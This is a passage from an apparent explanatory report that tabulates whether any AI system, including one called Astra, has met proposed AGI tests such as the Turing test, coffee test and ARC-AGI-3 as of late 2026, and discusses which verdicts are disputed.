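This matters even though one company owns both models, because a general system also has to combine its abilities, as when a scientist remembers last month's failed experiment while planning the next. A company could legitimately connect its models and present them as one system, but testers would then have to run all the tests on the combination, because the software that chooses between the models can also make mistakes.

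### The tests and their results

The table shows whether any AI system, not only Astra, seems to have met the main proposed tests as of late November 2026. "Met" means that some system has reached the stated threshold, even if the test turned out to measure little. "Untested" means that nobody appears to have published a proper attempt by a leading system. The table omits METR's time horizons and Epoch's index because neither sets a threshold for AGI.

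| Test | Pass mark | Best current evidence | Who measured it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test, five minutes | Judges choose the machine about half the time or more | GPT-4.5 with a persona, 73% | Jones and Bergen | Met |
| Turing test, two hours with text, images and audio | Fool expert judges | None found | Nobody | Untested |
| Lovelace Test | Designers can't explain the output | Earlier GPT models, as listed by the AGI Society | Nobody, by an agreed procedure | Disputed |
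| Winograd sentences | 90% correct | Over 90% on the standard collection by 2019 | AI researchers | Met |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's home | Film of a robot using a capsule machine | Figure, the robot's maker | Untested |
| Robot student test | Earn a degree as a human student does | None found | Nobody | Untested |
| Piaget-MacGyver Room | Pass any test built from the room's objects | None found | Nobody | Untested |
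| Employment test | Do the jobs people are ordinarily paid to do | 83% on GDPval and about 4% on freelance projects, from different samples of digital work | OpenAI; Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Not met |
| Universal intelligence | None agreed | Scores for six simple learning agents | Legg and Veness | Untested |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100%, by matching successful people's efficiency | Astra, 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness | ARC Prize | Disputed |
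| Ten-ability definition | 100% | GPT-5, 57% | Hendrycks and colleagues | Not met |
| DeepMind's ten faculties | None for AGI; the human median in all ten is a minimum | No complete profile of a real system | Nobody | Untested |
| Marcus-Brundage wager | Eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Partial results on games and formal proofs | No agreed judges yet | Untested |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | Four criteria, met by one system | Different models on three of them | Various groups, as tallied by Mollick | Disputed |

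Some of these verdicts are debatable. Rapaport (*Has AI Succeeded?*, 2026) notes that people disagree about whether language models have passed the Turing test and what a pass would show. The table lists the five-minute version as met because the machine beat the stated mark, but a reader who insists on Turing's original game with a man and a woman could fairly call it disputed. The table lists the employment test as "not met", even though nobody has run it in full, because no system can yet do both an accountant's job and a cleaner's.

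Both clear passes are on narrow tests of language. Most of the tests that ask for a wide range of abilities have no result for any recent system, so they provide no evidence for or against Brockman and Huang's claims. Some will have no result until robots improve. But the ten-ability tasks, the Remote Labor Index and a two-hour Turing test need no robot, and OpenAI could pay outsiders to run all three on Astra for a tiny fraction of what it spent on training.
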